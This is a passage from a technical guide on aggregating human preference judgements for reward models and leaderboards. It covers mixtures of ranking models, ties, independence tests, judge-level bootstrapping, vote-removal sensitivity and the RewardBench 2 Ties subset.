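Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of judges could like each option best, given the pairwise results, and choose a policy that suits that range. Sometimes the results allow only one set of shares. In the 60/40 example, a judge whose favourite is B must prefer B to A, so at most 40% can like B best. By the same reasoning, at most 60% like A best and nobody likes C best. These limits add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares.

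Proportional responses make sense for matters of taste, such as whether a story should be funny, but less so for factual questions. If 40% of judges were mistaken about a fact, 40% of responses would give a wrong answer.

### Finding the groups

A developer who wants to know what the groups are can fit a *mixture of Plackett–Luce models*, which assumes that each judge belongs to one of a few unknown groups, each with its own worths. Fitting usually alternates between estimating how likely each judge is to belong to each group, given the current worths, and using those probabilities to refit each group's worths and size. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that use a similar procedure to train a separate policy for each group.

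Pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to identify differing preferences. In a 2025 paper on DPO, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue that developers need comparisons of three options. If each anonymous judge makes only one pairwise comparison, the data show only how judges split on each pair, so the two populations that split evenly on every pair look identical. Asking judges to pick the best of three options distinguishes the populations, because the picks split 50%, 0% and 50% in one and evenly in the other.

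With three options and judges who have fixed rankings, pairwise choices and three-way picks together determine the share of judges who hold each ranking. Judges who prefer B to C either rank B first or rank the options A, B, C. The share who rank them A, B, C is therefore the share who prefer B to C minus the share who pick B when offered all three. In the 60/40 example, this is 100% − 40% = 60%. The calculation works only if judges have the same preferences in both formats.

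With four options, judges' top picks no longer determine how many judges hold each ranking. Suppose half the judges rank A, B, C, D and half rank B, A, D, C. The share picking each option from any choice set would be the same if half ranked A, B, D, C and half ranked B, A, C, D. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations.

An even split doesn't always mean that people fall into groups with different preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether observed disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, answers they couldn't give because they were forced to choose, or both.

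Even if the groups are clear, the developer has to decide which group's scores to use for a new user. If nothing is known about that user, the assistant needs a way to combine the groups' scores.

### When a single score is good enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a single score trained with Bradley–Terry can put responses in order of their average value to the judges. This holds, under mild further conditions, when each judge's opinion of a response differs from the average opinion by a random amount that is independent between responses and has the same distribution for all of them. The judges still disagree, but their disagreement doesn't favour any response. In the 60/40 example, independence fails because the judges who dislike A like both B and C more than the other judges do.

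Xu and colleagues likewise call the IIA problem "not pronounced" when a reward model is trained on pairs in the usual way. In their Oppenheimer experiment, the reward model's accuracy of about 70% was close to the best possible, because the simulated judges favoured GPT-4's answers only about 70% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment on HH-RLHF shows what a single score can do and where it fails. Judges chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model had no information about which instruction they had followed. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people about which response was more helpful, and how often it scored a harmful response above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

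| Training data and score | Agreed on helpfulness | Preferred the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both, one score | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Both, cautious score from a distribution | 66.2% | 13.4% |

Combining the data lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only about 4 percentage points. On jailbreak prompts, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the combined model ranked the harmful response higher a quarter of the time.

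The last row uses *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of possible scores for each response. The range is wide when some judges would rate the response highly and others very poorly. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 1st percentile of this range, which nearly halved the failures on jailbreak prompts compared with a single score. The improvement came from using this low percentile, because without it the same model scored the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time.

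A single score trained on pairs is a reasonable default for a developer whose judges mostly agree about what makes a good response. It is much riskier for prompts on which identifiable groups want different things or two goals conflict. For those prompts, the developer should record who judged each pair and under which instructions, so that separate scores can be fitted later.

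## Checking how far the order can be trusted

In several examples so far, treating the same answers differently put a different option first. The fitted scores look just as definite in those cases, so the developer has to check for the problem. Simple counts are a sensible place to start, because a fault in the data can make every later check misleading.

### Count every kind of answer

The developer should count wins, ties and each kind of abstention by judge, prompt type, option and month. Some unevenness is due to chance. If judges call ties on 20% of questions overall, a judge who has answered 50 questions could easily have called between 5 and 15. A judge who has called 25 is probably using the tie button differently from the others.

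Ties and rejections are a warning sign when they cluster by judge, type of prompt or date. If one judge accounts for many of the ties, the developer should check which buttons that judge saw and whether the order changes without that judge's answers. If ties or rejections cluster on one type of prompt, the developer can fit a separate model to each type. If rejections increase over time, as "both bad" votes did on Chatbot Arena, the developer needs a common reference for answers from different months before pooling them.

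### Check the links between options

The developer should then check that a chain of wins leads from every option to every other, since otherwise some score gaps have no finite estimate. If some chains are missing, judges need to compare options across the groups that aren't linked in both directions.

It is also a problem if too few comparisons connect two groups of assistants. Suppose the only connection is 12 comparisons between one member of each group, which split 7 to 5. The gap between those two assistants has a standard error of about 0.6, and more comparisons inside each group won't reduce it.

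### Refit under each defensible treatment

Next, the developer lists the treatments that suit the question judges answered, fits the scores under each one and tabulates the ranks. The form rules out some treatments. For example, if judges picked a top two without ordering them, the developer can't model the two as equally good. Writing the list before seeing any scores removes the temptation to choose a treatment because of which option it ranks first.

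A swap between two options with almost equal scores matters little. If first place changes, or two options with clearly different scores trade places, the developer should report both orders and ask judges to compare the affected options directly.

### Predict answers that the fit hasn't used

Held-out answers can show which treatments describe the judges badly. The developer sets aside some prompts, perhaps a fifth, and fits the scores to the rest. The developer then compares the predicted shares of wins, ties and rejections on the held-out prompts with the actual shares. If the model predicts 30% ties for a pair but the judges call ties 60% of the time, the model probably needs separate tie parameters for different types of prompt.

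Many evaluations report only accuracy on decisive pairs, which is how often the higher-scored option won among comparisons that had a winner. This can't compare treatments of ties, because it leaves the ties out. In the earlier example, A beat C by 30 to 10 with 60 ties, and B beat C by 70 to 30 with none. All seven treatments scored both A and B above C, so each is right on 100 of the 140 decisive comparisons, or 71%, even though they differ on whether A or B comes first.

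*Log loss over all outcomes* is a better measure. For each held-out answer, we take minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice, whether a win, a tie or a rejection. We then average over all the answers, and lower is better. Ameli and colleagues' average negative log-likelihood per vote is the same quantity.

Every treatment has to give a probability to every answer that the form allowed. Otherwise the losses aren't comparable, as in Wainer's study. Discarding ties or counting them as half-wins gives no probability of a tie, so the developer can keep the scores from either method fixed and fit only a tie parameter.

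The loss has two parts, because the probability that A wins is the probability that there is a winner multiplied by the probability that the winner is A, given that there is one. The table gives both parts for the example, assuming the held-out answers split exactly as the original ones did. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Treatment | Accuracy, decisive pairs | Loss: winner or tie? | Loss: which winner? | Total | First |
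|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties, add one tie parameter | 71% | 0.62 | 0.42 | 1.04 | A |
| Half-wins, add one tie parameter | 71% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.03 | B |
| Davidson, one tie parameter | 71% | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.02 | B |
| Davidson, separate tie parameters | 71% | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.75 | A |
| Rao–Kupper, separate thresholds | 71% | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.75 | B |

Giving all three outcomes equal probability would produce a log loss of 1.10, so the treatments with one shared tie parameter are hardly better than guessing. Separate parameters do far better, almost entirely because they improve predictions of which comparisons end in ties. But the last two rows have the same loss and put different assistants first, so we can't use log loss to choose between their orders here.

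With separate parameters, both models assign zero probability to a tie between B and C, so a single such tie in the held-out data would make the loss infinite. Adding a small number of imaginary ties to each pair before fitting prevents this.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag worked on a similar problem in machine translation. In *Ties Matter* (2023), they objected to how standard measures of agreement between automatic metrics and human judges treated ties. They proposed measuring accuracy over all pairs and giving a metric credit for a tie when the judges also called one. Most metrics produce fine-grained scores that rarely tie exactly, so the method also finds a threshold for each metric and counts any smaller difference as a tie.

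The same tie-aware accuracy is easy to explain, and it works for reward models if the developer chooses the threshold on separate data. But it checks only one predicted answer per pair and ignores how confident the prediction was, so log loss is better when a model gives probabilities.

### Compare the same two options alone and in company

The developer can test the IIA assumption behind Luce's rule by showing only B and C to a randomly chosen group of judges and showing A, B and C to the rest.

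In the earlier example of 140 answers, B beat C by 30 to 20 when A was present and lost by 10 to 30 when A was absent. The odds of B over C were 1.5 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, a ratio of 4.5. The logarithm of this ratio is 1.50, with a standard error of √(1/30 + 1/20 + 1/10 + 1/30), or 0.47. Under the rule the logarithm should be zero, but it is more than three standard errors above zero.

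After a result like this, the developer shouldn't pool the two formats. It is safer to report separate scores for each format and check the options for near-copies, which often cause the problem. A few failures are normal when many pairs are tested, since about five in 100 will differ by more than 1.96 standard errors even if the rule holds for all of them.

### Resample whole judges or prompts

The *bootstrap* is a convenient way to get intervals for scores and ranks. The developer resamples the dataset at random with replacement, refits the scores, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each score or rank is its interval.

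The interval depends on whether the developer resamples single comparisons or whole judges. Suppose 20 judges each compare A with B on 50 prompts, and A wins 55% of the 1,000 comparisons. Resampling single comparisons gives an interval of about 52% to 58% for A's share, so A seems to be ahead. But suppose half the judges pick A 65% of the time and the other half only 45%. The result then also depends on which judges the developer recruited. Resampling whole judges accounts for this and gives an interval of roughly 50% to 60%, so A's lead is no longer clear.

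Recruiting more judges helps more than asking the same judges more questions. With the same total number of answers, 100 such judges answering 10 questions each would give an interval of about 51% to 59%. If prompts also recur across judges, the developer can resample prompts too and report the wider interval.

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that evaluates language models with automated judges and resamples in this way. The tool resamples whole instructions to measure how well a judge agrees with people on individual answers, and resamples the language models to measure how well the judge ranks them. For one judge, gemma-4-31b-it, agreement beyond chance was 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.20. The rank correlation was 0.72, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.91. That interval is wide because there were only 20 language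 models to rank, and thousands more votes on the same 20 wouldn't have narrowed it much.

### Remove the most influential answers

A few unusual votes can also decide the order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched several leaderboards for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place.

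Removing every possible set of votes in turn would take far too long, so the method starts with the two closest-scoring models on either side of the cut-off, such as first and second place. It estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between them, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores. Because the refit is exact, every reversal the method reports is real, though it can miss others. The check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

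| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

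On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets strongly influence a Bradley–Terry fit. If a model has a 95% predicted chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

A lead can be sensitive to removing votes without being down to luck. Suppose A beats B by 50,500 to 49,500. That lead is more than three standard errors from an even split, yet removing 1,001 of A's wins, about 1% of the data, reverses it. Removing that many votes at random would almost never take only A's wins. The two-vote result is more serious because two votes are far fewer than the ordinary sampling error in a dataset of this size, so it is reasonable to conclude that the data can't separate the two models.

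Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also includes only six models, so the top two may be further apart. Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference between human and automated judges.

A developer who finds such votes should read them. GPT-5.1 classified both Chatbot Arena votes as atypical of what users would prefer. But deleting votes because they change the winner would let the developer choose the winner. Any rule for removing suspicious votes has to apply to the whole dataset, and if the order still depends on a handful of votes, the developer should report the models as level.

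### Compare groups of judges

If experts and novices judged the same options, the developer may want to know whether their preferences differ by more than chance. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) gives a test of whether the probability that one option beats another is the same in both groups for every pair. The test doesn't assume that either group follows the Bradley–Terry model.

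A simple version shows the idea. Suppose each group compares a pair k times, and the first option wins X times in one group and Y times in the other. An unbiased estimate of the squared difference between the two win probabilities is

[X(X − 1) + Y(Y − 1)] / [k(k − 1)] − 2XY/k²

Suppose the first option wins 8 of 10 comparisons among experts and 4 of 10 among novices. Squaring the raw difference of 0.4 gives 0.16, but part of that is sampling noise, and the estimate that corrects for it is 0.12. This estimate averages zero when the groups agree, as does the statistic that Rastogi and colleagues use, so a large total over all the pairs is evidence of a real difference.

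The test assumes that comparisons are independent, that there are no ties and that each group judges each pair more than once. With only one comparison per pair, disagreement on half the pairs could mean that both groups are evenly split on every pair, or that each group is unanimous but they hold opposite views on half the pairs. The data would look the same in both cases. For rankings, one version of the test assumes the Plackett–Luce model and another assumes less.

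With these tests, Rastogi and colleagues found that people's direct comparisons differed from comparisons derived from their ratings, and that sushi preferences differed by age, gender and region. They found no significant change between two seasons in the relative strength of teams in four European football leagues.

Preference data for AI training usually break the first two assumptions. To account for repeated answers from the same judge, the developer can shuffle the group labels among judges many times, keeping each judge's answers together, and see how often the total is at least as large as the real one. Tie rates need a separate comparison. If the groups do differ, the developer should fit their scores separately to see whether the order changes, since a large dataset can reveal differences too small to affect it.

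### Test the reward model on equally good answers

A reward model also needs checking for strong, arbitrary preferences among good answers. The original *RewardBench* (2024) can't detect these because it only checks whether the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a Ties subset of 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two tests. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and the second is whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the margin between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. If a reward model gives "red" 3, "green" 1 and "brown" 0, it passes the first test but fails the second, because "red" and "green" are 2 points apart and "green" is only 1 point above "brown".

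The table gives some of the results that Malik and colleagues report for models available in 2025.

| Model | Average, all six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best average scores well below the leaders on ties. But with only 102 prompts, a score near 80 has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so small differences in the last column mean little.

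Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on ties when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 on another and 87.6 on both combined. A reward model can therefore do well on this test without a tie-aware loss, although these are the best results from several training runs. Combining the datasets helped much less with some other starting models.

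It isn't clear how much a good Ties score matters in practice. When reward models selected the best of 16 responses on seven standard tasks, their average RewardBench 2 score predicted the results well (correlation 0.87), but the Ties score alone predicted them less well. Malik and colleagues point out that none of those tasks required the skill that Ties measures. The answers in Ties are also equal because they are all correct, which is a simpler case than two long explanations that people find equally good. A developer can add pairs of such explanations from held-out human ties.

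Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists the benchmark as a whole as not yet saturated. However, an overall RewardBench 2 score doesn't always include ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, excludes the Ties subset because it doesn't fit a format with one chosen and three rejected responses.

### What to report

Readers can repeat these checks only if the developer publishes enough detail. For automated judges, software can record much of it. JudgeArena, for instance, saves the judge's prompt settings, the software versions and every individual judgement with each run. For human judgements, a report should include:

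- the exact question and instructions, and how many options judges saw at once
- every button on the form, with the dates of any changes
- the number of wins, ties, rejections, "cannot compare" answers and skips, before any exclusions
- the number of judges and prompts, and which of them the developer resampled for the intervals
- the treatment of ties and abstentions, and the strength of any prior
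- the other treatments tried, and every rank that changed under them
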